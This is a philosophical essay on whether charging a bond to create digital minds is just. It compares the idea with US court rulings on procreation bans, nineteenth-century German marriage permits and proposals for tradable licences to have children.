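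A wealth requirement for digital minds improves on the marriage law in one way, because a bond secures money for a mind, at least when the creator can afford it. But the ban on pooling repeats that law's mistake about spouses, since it stops Cal and Dee from creating a mind together for reasons unrelated to the mind. There may also be gentler ways to collect the money. Justice Diane Sykes, dissenting in Oakley's case, suggested that the state could make him take a second job, intercept his tax refunds and put liens on his property. Cal could similarly pay 60 now and 40 in instalments, though the mind would then bear the risk of Cal losing a job.

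Later courts have mostly sided with the dissenters. In *State of Ohio v. Talty* (2004), a judge had ordered a man with six or seven children to make "all reasonable efforts" not to conceive another. The Supreme Court of Ohio struck the order down because it contained no way of lifting the ban if he started paying child support. The court also rejected the argument that the state could restrict him in any way it liked because it could have sent him to prison. Prisons may refuse conjugal visits for security, but that reason doesn't apply to a man on probation.

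That left open whether a ban would be lawful if it ended once the father paid. In 2014 an Ohio appeals court let such an order stand, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Ohio court to dad* reported, but only because it lacked the documents it needed to decide the merits. The Supreme Court of Ohio answered the question in *State v. Chapman* (2020), which concerned a father of 11 who owed more than $200,000. The justices struck down the ban even though he could get it lifted. Ohio punishes parents who do not pay what they can, so a father who can afford $1,000 a month and pays it has obeyed the law however many children he has. Justice Judith French dissented, arguing that a man with fewer children is more likely to manage to support them. The trial court removed the condition in March 2021, according to Legally Speaking Ohio's *Merit Decision*.

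Courts in other states have usually struck down such bans too. *Limits on Procreation as a Condition of Probation*, the UNC School of Government's survey of these cases, describes one exception. An Oregon court upheld an order barring an abusive father from having another child until he completed drug counselling and anger management, which a man can do without being rich.

The comparison between the 77 children and digital minds fails because fathers of 77 are rare enough for everyone else to make up the difference. Nobody could do that if Cal spread 60 across sixty minds. This supports some limit on digital minds, but limiting each person to one or two would work just as well as charging a price.

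### What would satisfy Cal

Cal could be making either of two complaints, and an older case shows how much they differ. An Oklahoma law of 1935 allowed the state to sterilise people after a third conviction for felonies involving "moral turpitude", but it exempted embezzlers. Skinner, who had stolen chickens once and committed armed robbery twice, challenged the law. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him in *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942) because of that exemption. A stranger who stole more than $20 and a clerk who pocketed the same sum from an employer's till had done much the same thing. Oklahoma otherwise punished them alike, but it would sterilise only the stranger after a third conviction. The state had no evidence that thieves pass on criminal tendencies and embezzlers do not.

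Justice William Douglas, who wrote the main opinion, left open whether Oklahoma could fix the problem by sterilising more people instead of fewer. He did not rule out a new law under which the state would sterilise embezzlers as well as Skinner.

Skinner won on a comparative complaint, that others were allowed to do what he was not. An absolute complaint is that society is denying a person something it owes to everyone, regardless of how it treats others. Suppose society stops Ada and Ben from creating minds too. Cal no longer has a comparative complaint, because nobody may now create minds, but he still has an absolute one, and Ada and Ben now have one as well.

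Conversely, if Ada topped up Cal's and Dee's money, Cal might have no absolute complaint left but could still object to Ada having eleven minds. The table is based on the provisional assumption that society owes everyone the chance to create one mind.

| Rule | Ada's minds | Cal's minds | Does Cal have an absolute complaint? | Does Cal have a comparative complaint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth requirement | 11 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
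| Ban on everyone | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Wealth requirement, with help towards a first mind | 11 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Equal shares | 3 | 3 | No | No |

The justices who sided with Redhail disagreed about how the law had wronged him. Marshall relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Justice John Paul Stevens also objected to unequal treatment, because among parents who had met their obligations, the rich could marry and the poor could not. Justice Potter Stewart thought this talk of equality obscured the real objection, which was that Wisconsin had invaded the freedom to marry. He did not think a state could tell people they were too poor to marry, however carefully it drew its categories.

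Stewart's view has some force in Cal's case. Few people would say that the state wrongs Cal by letting Ada buy a yacht he can't afford. Marshall himself examined the marriage law so closely because marriage is so important. The comparative complaint therefore seems to get much of its strength, though I doubt all of it, from the importance of what Cal is missing.

A town has no duty to build a swimming pool, but if it builds one and admits only homeowners, it insults renters, including those who can't swim.

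A ban on everyone would take a great deal from Ada and Ben and give Cal only equality, so the comparative complaint may be weak on its own. Still, Cal could reasonably care about not living under a law that sorts people by money, though the strength of his complaint may depend on what the money is for. Oklahoma's distinction between thieves and embezzlers had nothing to do with heredity, whereas the bond is related to upkeep, because a mind needs 100. So Cal's comparative complaint is weaker than Skinner's if the bond is 100 and Cal may raise it from anyone. It becomes stronger if society sets the bond at 500 to keep numbers down, or refuses to count Dee's money.

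### What a right to create minds would protect

Cal's absolute complaint depends on the claim that society owes people the chance to create a mind. The obvious argument for this claim appeals to the right to have children, but that right rests on several interests, which may not all apply to creating a mind.

Of the concerns in these cases, bodily integrity applies least to creating digital minds. Skinner faced a vasectomy, and Douglas stressed that the injury would be irreparable. Hazlewood's order did not interfere with Oakley's own body, but Bradley worried that Oakley would have a strong incentive to press any woman he made pregnant to have an abortion, since he would break the condition only when a child was born. A bond raises no such worry, because society can refuse Cal the use of a computer without interfering with anyone's body. The concern might still apply to a digital mind that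 wants to copy itself, if the state enforced the rule by altering its program.

One reason to let people have children they cannot support is that it is so hard to stop them decently. Bradley quoted a federal court's remark that a probation officer would have to follow the man around twenty-four hours a day. But the difficulty of physically controlling people cannot be the whole explanation. Wisconsin could withhold a marriage licence without touching anyone, and eight justices still thought the state had gone too far.

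Another interest is in raising a child. Marshall quoted an earlier ruling that liberty includes the right "to marry, establish a home and bring up children". This interest could carry over almost completely to a digital mind that needs bringing up. Someone who hopes to teach a young mind to talk, and to see what it makes of the world, wants much of what parents want. But adoption can also satisfy this interest. If there were young digital minds in need of homes, Cal might have a claim to raise one without having a claim to create another.

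Many people want a child who is genetically theirs, which adoption does not provide. A digital mind has no genes, but a creator might model it on themselves, and an exact copy would resemble its creator more closely than any child resembles a parent. Whether this would satisfy the same wish depends on why someone wants a genetic child. A copy would suit a person who wants to continue in some form after death, but not a couple who want a child that is partly each of them.

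The remaining interest is autonomy. Bradley quoted a ruling that protects the decision "whether to bear or beget a child" from unwarranted government intrusion. The interest must be narrower than the freedom to do as one likes, which would also cover building a garage. Having a child shapes the rest of a parent's life, and creating a digital mind may or may not do so. Letting the state choose who may reproduce is also dangerous. Douglas warned that in evil or reckless hands the power to sterilise could make whole groups "wither and disappear". A state that licensed the creation of minds would have a similar power. A fixed bond at least leaves officials little discretion to abuse, although it favours whichever groups are already rich.

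The strength of the absolute complaint therefore depends on who is making it. Suppose Dee wants one child-like mind and intends to raise it. Dee's body is not at stake, but Dee's interests in raising a child and shaping their own life are much like those of a couple who want a baby. If others could easily supply the missing 40, it is hard to see how they could justify refusing Dee and not the couple.

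A company that wants digital accountants has no body or family life, and whatever autonomy it has belongs to the people who own or run it, who want the accounts done. Regulators require new banks to hold a minimum amount of capital, which prevents poor people from founding banks, but hardly anyone thinks this wrongs them. If only companies wanted to create digital minds, a wealth requirement might seem just as unremarkable. A small firm could still object that the rule favours large ones, but its objection would be about fair competition.

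Suppose that Ada has made ten copies of herself and wants an eleventh. She will not be raising it, because it will start out knowing everything she knows. If she wanted something of herself to continue, ten copies are probably enough. In the American cases, Oakley had nine children and Chapman had eleven, but none of the justices suggested that either man had enough. That seems right for children, since each one is a new person whom the parents have yet to get to know. It is a less convincing way to think about an eleventh copy. The case for a first copy might be stronger, especially for a digital mind that has no other way to reproduce.

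The wealth requirement allows Ada her eleventh copy and the company its accountants, because both can pay. Dee has a better claim than either but gets nothing. Compensation of less than 40 would be a poor substitute for a child.

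## Marriage permits in nineteenth-century Germany

The Wisconsin law that stopped Redhail from marrying applied only to parents who owed child support. In much of nineteenth-century Central Europe, couples needed permission from local authorities to marry, and the authorities could refuse if they thought a couple could not support a family. Historians call this requirement the *politische Ehekonsens*, roughly "official consent to marriage".

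Legislators hoped that poor people who could not marry would not have children. Many had them anyway, and the children grew up with a lower standing than their neighbours. A wealth requirement for digital minds could likewise leave some minds with a lower standing, since some people will, like Cal, create one without paying the bond.

### Who could marry

In Württemberg, a kingdom in south-west Germany, the town or village council decided whether a couple could marry. Councils also paid for poor relief. Lipp explains in *Das Zwangszölibat der Mittellosen* ("The Forced Celibacy of the Destitute") that councils pressed for restrictions after the famine of 1816–17 because they hoped to have fewer paupers to support. A law of 1833 made couples prove that they had an adequate livelihood, and the state tightened the rules in 1852. A couple needed a business or farm of their own, or a certain amount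 of capital. Councils distrusted factory wages, since an employer could dismiss a worker at any time. They could also turn away people who wasted money or led what the council considered a dissolute life.

Workers who had moved to find a job also had to buy citizenship in their new town before they could settle there. In Esslingen this cost 1,000 to 1,500 gulden around the middle of the century, or between four and eight years' pay for a factory worker, who earned 180 to 250 gulden a year. The price rose by a tenth for each child.

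Even couples who had the money could be refused permission to marry. In Bavaria, a day labourer, Leonhard Büttner, and his fiancée, Margaretha Weiss, had children in 1812 and 1816 but could not marry. *Culture, Community, and Class in the Bavarian Marriage Process, 1789-1849* reports that Margaretha's dowry finally brought them up to the required sum in 1821. But no community would let Leonhard settle there, so they still could not marry until the local pastor persuaded the town council. The study concludes that hatred within the community did more to keep them apart than economic worries did. A bond would have served this couple better than the council, since anyone who pays a bond may go ahead.

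The laws ended at different times. The North German Confederation, led by Prussia, abolished marriage permits in 1868. Its *Gesetz über die Aufhebung der polizeilichen Beschränkungen der Eheschließung* ("Law on the Abolition of Police Restrictions on Marriage") stopped officials from refusing couples for lacking housing, wealth or a good reputation, or for being at risk of poverty. Württemberg relaxed its rules from 1862 and dropped them on 1 January 1871, after joining the new German Empire. Bavaria liberalised its law in 1868 but kept some restrictions until 1916.

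### What changed when the laws ended

Official records suggest that the laws had a mild effect, but the figures are hard to interpret. Lipp estimates that the laws blocked only 6 to 8 per cent of marriages in Württemberg. The historian Klaus-Jürgen Matz found that refusals amounted to 0.35 per cent of permitted marriages in Stuttgart and more than 9 per cent in some rural districts. Guinnane and Ogilvie (2013) point out in *A Two-Tiered Demographic System* that such figures may include couples who succeeded on a second attempt or married elsewhere, which would exaggerate the effect. The figures also leave out everyone who expected a refusal and never applied, and a Württemberg official suspected in 1861 that there were many such couples.

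Knodel (1967), in *Law, Marriage and Illegitimacy in Nineteenth-Century Germany*, used census data to study what happened after repeal, comparing states that had kept the restrictions until about 1871 with states that already let people marry freely. The comparison helps separate the effect of repeal from changes happening all over Germany. Knodel concluded that the laws had kept people from marrying but had done much less to keep them from having children.

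The figures from Württemberg fit this conclusion. Lipp reports that births outside marriage rose from about 10 per cent of all births in the 1830s to 18 per cent by the end of the 1850s. The share fell to 8 per cent within four years of the repeal of the marriage restrictions, and later settled at about 4 per cent. In 1850 it was 12.9 per cent in Württemberg and 6 per cent in West Prussia, which had no such restrictions.

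Knodel's data covered Württemberg as a whole, combining Stuttgart with villages where councils were much stricter. Guinnane and Ogilvie studied three small Württemberg communities, Wildberg, Ebhausen and Auingen. They reconstructed families by linking parish records of births, marriages and deaths from 1558 to 1914, and compared each community before and after repeal. Marriages surged in all three and then fell back to their earlier level, which suggests that a backlog of couples had been waiting to marry. The share of births outside marriage immediately dropped by about half and stayed lower for the rest of the century. According to Lipp, some of the couples who married in 1871 and 1872 had waited more than twenty years and already had many children.

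Guinnane and Ogilvie describe a society of "insiders", who could marry, and "outsiders", who could not. Insider women typically married only in their late twenties and then had very large families. Outsider men tended to leave. More of the outsider women stayed, and those who had children had fewer than married women did.

The share of people who never married is the closest available measure of exclusion, because the registers do not record who was an insider or an outsider. The table gives this share for people who died between 1875 and 1899 aged fifty or over, most of whom had reached marrying age under the old laws. It also gives infant mortality for 1850 to 1874, excluding recorded stillbirths.

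| Community | Women who never married | Men who never married | Boys who died before age one | Girls who died before age one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auingen | 2% | 5% | 35% | 27% |
| Ebhausen | 20% | 11% | 34% | 33% |
| Wildberg | 30% | 19% | 39% | 28% |

About 10 per cent of adults across western Europe never married, so Wildberg was extreme. The figures for men probably understate how many were excluded, because they omit men who left.

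Infant mortality was terrible everywhere, including in Auingen, where nearly all the women who stayed had married. Guinnane and Ogilvie think the main reason was that mothers did little breastfeeding, perhaps because they could not spare the time from work. They say that outsiders' children died at even higher rates, but give no separate figure for infant deaths. They report that children of unmarried mothers appear in the registers as stillborn about twice as often as other children, and suggest that unmarried women were poorer and more often had to work late into pregnancy. Marriage might not have changed either, so the gap does not show how many children died because a council refused their parents permission to marry.

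The effect of repeal on marriage is also hard to isolate. Württemberg abolished its guilds in 1864, and becoming a guild master had been one of the main ways to qualify for marriage. Unification also brought the right to move freely within Germany. In the published version of their study, Guinnane and Ogilvie ran a rough statistical test and found marriages well above trend in Wildberg and Ebhausen from the early 1860s to the late 1870s, but the result for Auingen was less clear. They do not regard this as a proper test of the law's effects.

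In Bavaria, about a fifth of births were outside marriage in the late 1840s, and in Munich and Würzburg the share regularly exceeded two-fifths. Marriages rose by 60 per cent in 1869, the year after the law changed. But Brown and Guinnane (2001), in *The Fertility Transition in Bavaria*, note that the strictest legislation came after an earlier rise in births outside marriage, so the law may have been partly a response to such births as well as a cause of them.

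Abolishing marriage permits seems to have made little difference in one part of Austria. Sumnall (2020), in *The Social and Legal Reception of Illegitimate Births in the Gurk Valley*, studied an Alpine valley where farms passed to a single heir and many people spent their lives as servants in other households. Austria abolished the permits in 1868, but births outside marriage peaked in the 1880s and 1890s, at 90 per cent of all births in the valley's western parishes. People there were still too poor to set up a household, and the local priests regarded some unmarried couples as married in all but ceremony.

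The permits probably prevented many marriages in Württemberg, given how quickly things changed when they ended. The number of births they prevented is much less certain. A bond might limit the number of digital minds more effectively than the permits limited births, because creating a digital mind requires hardware that the state can inspect and conceiving a child does not. But if enforcement is weak, a bond may result in unfunded minds rather than fewer minds.

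### The children of refused couples

Magdalene Schneider was a servant from the village of Kiebingen. In December 1858, when she was pregnant, she asked its council for permission to marry Wendelin Raidt, a mason to whom she had long been engaged. She had no money, and he had 195 gulden in land and cash. The council refused. Six months later she had a daughter, and the authorities locked her up for two days as punishment. The council in Wendelin's village refused the couple too. They appealed and won, but by then two years had passed and Magdalene had a second child.

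The council's decision raises different questions about the two children. The daughter had already been conceived when Magdalene applied, so she would have existed whatever the council decided. The decision determined only whether her parents would be married when she was born. If the refusal made her life worse, the council harmed her, and there is no non-identity problem.

The second child probably would not have existed without the refusal. If the couple had married in 1858, they would almost certainly have conceived their next child at a different time, and it would have been a different person. The daughter might not have existed either if there had never been such a law, since her parents might have married years earlier. So neither child can easily claim that the *law* made them worse off, as long as their lives were worth living.

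But both could complain about how the authorities treated them after they were born. Jacob Gerber, a stonemason, lived with Pauline Maier and supported their children, but the council in Esslingen would not let them marry because he had no property and came from elsewhere. The police pursued him for eighteen years. In 1846 he begged the council not to separate him from his three children and described how officers took him away even when he slept in a separate room of the house where Maier lived. Lipp also reports that the larger towns expelled poor, unmarried women from elsewhere as soon as they became pregnant, so that the women's home communities would have to look after them.

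Gerber's children already existed when the police came for their father. Leaving the family alone would have been better for those same children, so they had grounds for complaint even if the marriage law had led to their existence. Someone who introduced your parents to each other may be partly responsible for your existence, but that does not entitle them to steal from you.

The refused couples also bore much of the harm. In 1866 the jurist Friedrich Thudichum published the story of one couple who spent a total of 41 days under arrest over fifteen years and had five children. Others emigrated. The village of Kiebingen paid for Antonia Wittel to go to America with her fiancé and the youngest of her three children, and was glad to be rid of someone it might have had to support. The parents could object to the refusal on the grounds discussed in Cal's case, but their children had no permit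 to apply for and had broken no rule.

### Minds created without a bond

Once Cal has created Eli with only 60, Eli is in much the same position as Gerber's children. Even if the poor start itself did not wrong Eli, the state could still wrong Eli afterwards, for example by refusing Eli the protection from abuse that it gives other minds.

Bostrom and Shulman's Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, the part of their non-discrimination test that concerns origins, supports this. Under this principle, a difference in origin alone cannot give one of two otherwise identical minds a lower moral status. If Eli is just like the mind that Ben created lawfully, an hour of pain matters as much for Eli as for that mind, regardless of the missing 40.

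Beings with the same moral status need not be treated the same in every respect. A doctor may give a scarce drug to the patient who will benefit more, and parents may favour their own children over strangers. Bostrom and Shulman add an example in which treatment depends on origin. If someone mass-produces copies illegally, the law might give those copies less political power than similar minds with a different origin, both to reduce the incentive to make such copies and to mitigate the consequences.

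This is consistent with the principle, since ten-year-olds have full moral status and cannot vote. But the usual explanation is that children cannot yet vote well, and an illegal copy of an adult may be as capable as any other voter. The limit therefore has to rest on the two reasons Bostrom and Shulman give.

The second is the more convincing. Suppose Ada secretly makes a thousand copies of herself just before an election. If they all vote, she gets what she broke the law to get, and everyone else loses control of the result. The state can refuse to count those votes without blaming the copies for anything. This reason does not apply to Eli, however. One extra voter hardly changes an election, and Cal wanted a companion, not a vote. A rule that took away the vote from every mind created without a bond would therefore go well beyond what Bostrom and Shulman suggest. (Whether *lawful* copies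 should have reduced votes is a different matter.)

Deterrence works only on creators who care about what the copies lose. Someone who wants votes has no reason to make copies who cannot vote, but someone who wants workers might prefer copies who cannot. The German laws heavily penalized unmarried parents and their children, but births outside marriage kept rising. The penalties may have prevented some of these births, but they did not stop the increase.

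Penalties also give people a reason to hide what they have done. Between 1836 and 1848, courts in Württemberg convicted 60 women of killing their newborn children and 92 of concealing a birth. Lipp describes a woman who smothered her fifth child in 1848 because she saw no other way out. The marriage laws were surely not the only cause. But someone who faces punishment for creating a mind without the required funds could have a similar motive, and deleting a mind would be much easier than killing a child. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people could create, imprison and murder digital minds unseen inside a private computer. They suggest that a digital inspector could search the machine, report any crime and then discard its memories of everything else.

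Giving creators a way to come forward might protect more minds than inspection alone. In Austria, parents who married could have their earlier children made legitimate, and Sumnall notes that this was especially common in Carinthia, the province that includes the Gurk valley. A bond rule could similarly give Eli ordinary legal standing as soon as anyone paid the missing 40. Giving Eli that standing from the start and pursuing the 40 separately would be better still, because Eli cannot control when Cal or anyone else pays.

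The comparison with children fails when a mind illegally copies itself. Gerber's children had no part in their parents' decisions, but an exact copy of Ada will remember deciding to break the law. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies may share responsibility, much as people are responsible for what they did when they were younger. If so, Ada's illegal copies may have a weaker complaint about losing their votes than a new mind would. This argument does not apply if a thief copies Dee without permission, because that copy does not remember planning the crime and is itself a victim of it. Bostrom and Shulman say pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping.

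A limit on political power can also affect other parts of life, because people who cannot vote find it harder to defend their other rights. Bostrom and Shulman say the most important function of their principles is to stop digital minds from becoming "an abused subordinate caste". Württemberg's towns distinguished between full citizens (who could vote), residents with fewer rights, and outsiders. The workers whom councils turned away often had no say in choosing the council, and in 1865 their associations had to petition the king to end the restrictions. Mantl (1999) argues in *Legal Restrictions on Marriage* that similar laws in Tyrol and Vorarlberg, in western Austria, did more to preserve existing inequalities than to tackle the causes of poverty.

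If a society restricts the votes of Ada's thousand copies, it could lower this risk by guaranteeing their upkeep and legal protection, and by ending the restriction once they no longer threaten to decide elections on her behalf. It would be much harder to justify a restriction that lasted for life and passed to any minds the copies later created lawfully. Those minds would have lower standing because of an offence committed before they existed, by someone who was not their creator.

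## Tradable licences to have children

Town councils in Württemberg let couples with property marry and refused many of the rest. In 1964 the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed giving everyone the same licence to have children and letting people sell it. He was worried about overpopulation and wanted to limit births while leaving people as free as possible.

In *Population policy through tradable procreation entitlements*, de la Croix and Gosseries (2009) call Boulding's scheme one of the first proposals for tradable rights of any kind. Their 2006 discussion paper of the same title quotes it at length. Each girl approaching maturity would receive a certificate for 2.2 children, or whatever number kept the population steady. The certificates would come in units of a "deci-child", and a woman would need ten for each legal child. She could buy, inherit or be given more. Boulding expected the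 rich, and people who particularly loved children, to buy from "the poor, the nuns, the maiden aunts, and so on". In a version for both sexes, every child would receive eleven or twelve units and couples would combine theirs. The philosopher Patrick Suppes favoured one "birthright" per person, so that a couple could have two children before having to buy more.

Boulding thought the market would make incomes more equal, because the rich would spend their money on children while the poor had fewer children and grew richer. He also saw that a very high price could shut people out, and suggested grants for parents who were "deserving but impecunious". David Heer proposed an adjustment to the scheme in 1975, in which the government could buy up licences to match the number of children born without one. That would be a humane way to deal with Eli, the mind Cal created with only 60, since the total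 would stay on target without anyone taking anything from Eli.

### When the poor buy and when they sell

Poorer families often have more children than richer ones, so it isn't obvious that the poor would be the sellers. To find out, De la Croix and Gosseries built a model with skilled and unskilled households, which earn different wages. Parents care about their own consumption, how many children they have, and each child's chance of becoming skilled. Paying for more education improves that chance, and the children of skilled parents start with better odds. Every child gets some education free.

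In the model, raising a child takes a fixed share of a parent's working time. Skilled parents lose more in wages as a result, so without any policy they have fewer children and spend more on educating each one. The model leaves out infertility and child deaths, and it assumes that fines deter everyone from breaking the rules.

In de la Croix and Gosseries's model, the government sets a target number of children per person and gives each adult that many licences, called allowances. A parent hands one back at each birth and may buy or sell allowances at any time. If the government wants more births, it can use exemptions instead. A parent earns an exemption for each child above the target, and anyone with fewer children must buy exemptions to make up the difference. Exemptions move money from rich to poor, because poorer parents have more children and so have exemptions to sell.

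Allowances can affect the income gap between skilled and unskilled households in three ways. Having fewer children frees time for work, which widens the gap because skilled parents earn more per hour. But unskilled parents had more children to begin with, so an equal quota makes them cut back further and frees more of their time, which narrows the gap. These two effects occur even without trade. The third comes from the payments for licences, which can either widen or narrow the gap.

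Suppose a licence costs *p*, an unskilled parent has *U* children and a skilled parent has *S*. Because everyone starts with the same number of licences, trading changes the income gap by *p*(*U* − *S*). If unskilled parents have more children, they are buying licences from skilled parents and the gap widens. If they have fewer, they are selling and it narrows. (One sentence in the 2006 paper has the sign the wrong way round, but its formula for the income gap and its diagram agree with this.)

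As long as both groups pay for some education, unskilled parents sell when

*p* > θ / (1 − φν)

where θ is the value of the free education each child receives, φ is the share of a parent's time that one child takes, and ν is the number of licences per person. In words, the price of a licence must be higher than the value of a child's free education, divided by the share of time a parent would have left after raising the permitted number of children. If poor parents would not pay for any education, a lower price can be enough.

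In an example with invented figures, an unskilled parent who worked full time would earn 40 and a skilled parent 100. The two groups are the same size, each child takes a tenth of a parent's time, and free education is worth 1 per child. Parents care as much about having children as about consumption, and a 1 per cent increase in a child's total education raises the child's chance of becoming skilled by half a per cent. Without licences, unskilled parents would have 3.33 children on average and skilled parents 2.78.

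| Licences per person | Price of a licence | Children per unskilled parent | Children per skilled parent | Who sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.11 | 3.25 | 2.75 | Skilled parents |
| 2.5 | 1.33 | 2.50 | 2.50 | Nobody |
| 2 | 3.35 | 1.84 | 2.16 | Unskilled parents |

With three licences each, the limit hardly binds and licences are very cheap. Unskilled parents want more children than skilled parents do, so they buy licences from them, which favours the rich. With two licences each, the price is about thirty times higher. It takes a much larger share of an unskilled parent's income of 40 than of a skilled parent's income of 100, so unskilled parents have fewer children than skilled parents and sell their spare licences. Each unskilled parent receives only about 0.54 from these sales.

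These results are about income, and de la Croix and Gosseries say that they do not measure how satisfied people are. An unskilled parent who buys a licence has less money but has a child they wanted, and could have kept to the original allotment instead. A parent who sells has more money and perhaps one child fewer than they hoped for. Trade can therefore "favour the rich" without making the poor worse off than a fixed quota would, or "favour the poor" without giving them what they most wanted.

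Cheap licences may be less likely to favour the rich when they are for digital minds. If the bond covers everything a mind needs and society provides nothing free, θ is zero, and de la Croix and Gosseries show that trade then favours the poor at any licence price. The rich might gain if, for example, the state gave every new mind free computing. According to the model, initially giving countries licences in proportion to their existing birth rates would help poor countries, because they have more births. Allocating licences for digital minds in proportion to how many each party already creates would help whoever was creating the most.

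### The same twelve minds

Now suppose Ada, Ben, Cal and Dee receive three licences each. Creating a mind takes one licence as well as a bond of 100, and the ban on borrowing and pooling remains. A licence costs 20. Ada buys eight, three each from Cal and Dee and two from Ben. She creates eleven minds and Ben creates one.

These are exactly the twelve minds that existed under the wealth requirement. The only difference is in how much money people have left.

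| Person | Minds under either rule | Money left under the wealth requirement | Money left after trading licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 11 | 200 | 40 |
| Ben | 1 | 50 | 90 |
| Cal | 0 | 60 | 120 |
| Dee | 0 | 60 | 120 |

Cal also had a new option. He could have sold two licences instead of three, which would have given him exactly 100 for a bond and left him one licence to use with it. If Dee had done the same, Ada could have bought only six licences, and she would have created nine minds and each of the others one.

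This depends on the price. If licences sold for 15, Cal would have only 90 after selling two and still couldn't create a mind. At 40, he would need to sell only one. Cheap licences fail Cal as well, but not for the reason in de la Croix and Gosseries's model, where the poor buy them.

The example helps separate the objection that the wealth requirement treats would-be creators unfairly from the objection that it lets the wealthy decide what the future population will be like. Trading licences changes how society treats Cal but not which minds exist. If your objection fades once Cal has had a real chance to create a mind and has taken the money instead, it was about fairness to creators. If it stays just as strong, it may be about who will exist, though that leaves open whether a population with so many of Ada's minds wrongs anyone.

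Conversely, suppose Cal and Dee may not create any minds, but Ada gets the programs that they and Ben would have run under equal shares. She creates her own three minds and eight of theirs, while Ben creates the remaining one. If a mind's identity depends on its program and not on who runs it, this is the same population that equal shares would have produced. Cal and Dee still seem to have a complaint, so concern about the population can't be the whole objection either.

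China's former one-child policy suggests that the two concerns are separate in practice as well. Michael Sandel's *What Money Can't Buy* (2012) describes how wealthy parents came to treat the fine for an extra child as a price. The fine was as much as $31,000 in large cities, far more than an average worker could afford. One couple in Guangzhou put 200,000 yuan on a desk at the birth control office and asked officials not to disturb them again. The government raised fines for the rich, kept celebrities who broke the rule off television and barred some executives from government contracts. Sandel notes that few wealthy people were having extra children, so these measures can't have been mainly meant to reduce births. He thinks officials wanted to keep the fine from becoming a fee, which would have meant that the state was selling the right to extra children.

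### Whether paying Cal is enough

Some people who don't care who makes up the population will still object to Ada's eleven minds, because they don't think paying Cal settles the matter.

One reason is that he may have sold out of desperation. In Sandel's 1998 lectures, *What Money Can't Buy*, a peasant agrees to sell a kidney to feed a starving family, and Sandel argues that poverty in effect coerces him. Sandel (2013) adds that to know whether a market choice is free, we have to ask which social inequalities undermine consent.

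Cal isn't in that position, since he could have sold two licences and created a mind. But suppose he also needs medicine that costs 110. To buy it, he has to sell all three licences and give up the mind he wanted. He then has a serious complaint, but it seems to be mainly about the medicine. If society banned the sale of licences to protect him, he would have only 60, too little for either the medicine or a bond.

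Philosophers call this a double bind, because allowing the sale takes advantage of people's poverty and forbidding it takes away one of the few things they could sell. *The Double Bind Revisited* (2025), which discusses markets in the body, argues that opponents of such markets must make some concession to this problem if they want to get from today's society to a more just one. Here the better remedy is to give Cal the medicine. If he then keeps a licence and creates a mind, the problem was his need for medicine, but if he still sells all three, it is harder to object on his behalf.

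Another reason is that it may be wrong to sell a right to have children. Sandel compares a fixed quota of one child per couple with a tradable voucher for one child. Economists would prefer the voucher, because buyer and seller both gain and everyone else can still have one child. Sandel worries that under unequal conditions vouchers would make children a luxury good. He also thinks that buying another couple's voucher is like bribing them to stay childless, and that knowing you had done this might taint your love for your child.

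Sandel calls this second worry an argument from corruption and says that it would remain even if everyone were equally rich, so it isn't about fairness to Cal. It isn't about which minds exist either, so some people who still object after Cal has been paid may have this worry rather than one about the population. But it doesn't explain well why people object to the wealth requirement in the first place. A bond pays for the new mind's needs, and under the wealth requirement nobody pays anyone else to give up having a child. Someone moved mainly by Sandel's worry should find tradable licences *more* objectionable than the bond.

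It is also debatable how much selling a licence would damage people's attitudes. In Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, Debra Satz replies to Sandel that how we value something is not closely tied to whether we buy and sell it. A paid carer can love the children she looks after, and a religious person can buy a bible without thinking the price measures its worth. The essay *Should everything be for sale?* points out that critics of these markets often allow people to give away what they may not sell, such as a kidney. Suppose Cal, Dee and Ben gave Ada their eight licences for nothing. The same twelve minds would exist, and no sale would have corrupted anyone's attitudes. But Cal would be 60 poorer than if he had sold, and many people would find Ada's position more troubling.

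Society could compromise by letting people sell every licence except the first. Conly (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that people can lack a right to have a child even when the child would be happy, for instance when population pressure threatens the welfare of others. In the title of her book on the subject, she asks whether we have a right to *more* than one. If the first child matters most, it is less worrying to treat additional licences as ordinary property. Under this rule Cal would still have his 100 and one licence. But if he doesn't want a mind, the rule costs him 20 and gives him nothing he wants.

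The last reason is that everyone gets the same number of licences, but some people have much more money than others. Cal can never use all three of his licences, because he cannot raise 300. At a price of 20 per licence, he can create at most one mind, while Ada can create eleven. The economist Herman Daly, who also defended Boulding's scheme, argued that any injustice of this sort comes from existing inequalities, and that the licences would not make it worse. That is true of Cal, who has twice as much money as he would have had under the wealth requirement, but it doesn't show that the result is fair. If Ada stole her fortune, or if Cal's parents were never allowed to own property, paying Cal 20 for each licence doesn't correct that injustice.

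Giving everyone the same amount to start with removes this problem from the comparison. Dividing the existing 1,570 equally would give each person 392.50. After paying for three bonds, Ada would have 92.50 left, too little for another licence and bond, so she could not create eleven minds. Suppose instead that the society is richer and all four people have 1,300. Ada loves creating minds and spends nearly everything she has on it. Ben wants to create only one, and Cal and Dee would rather travel. The other three sell Ada the same eight licences at the same price, and the same twelve minds are created.

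Now Cal had every opportunity that Ada had. He isn't desperate, and he ends up with 1,360. He has no obvious complaint as a would-be creator. Anyone who still dislikes the result, and doesn't simply object to selling licences, is probably thinking about the minds. Eleven of the twelve are Ada's, even if that came about fairly.

### A lottery for licences

A lottery would avoid selling the licences. *Taming Chance* (Elster 1987), a pair of lectures on making decisions by lot, mentions a proposal to distribute the right to have children this way. Suppose all four people still have 1,300, and nobody may sell or give away a licence. Society draws two names. The first person drawn gets eleven licences and the second gets one. There is a one in twelve chance that Ada comes first and Ben second, and in that case the population is again the same as under the wealth requirement.

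Cal had the same chance as Ada, so he can't complain that the draw favoured her, but he could object to having a lottery at all. Elster quotes Augustine's advice to draw lots when two people have equal claims to something "which cannot be given to two". That reason doesn't apply here, because twelve licences can easily be divided among four people. If there were only three licences, it would apply, and a lottery might be the fairest option. Even then, the loser couldn't create a mind and would get no payment, whereas Cal was paid 60 for his licences. If society owes everyone the chance to create one mind, giving someone a losing ticket may not meet that obligation.

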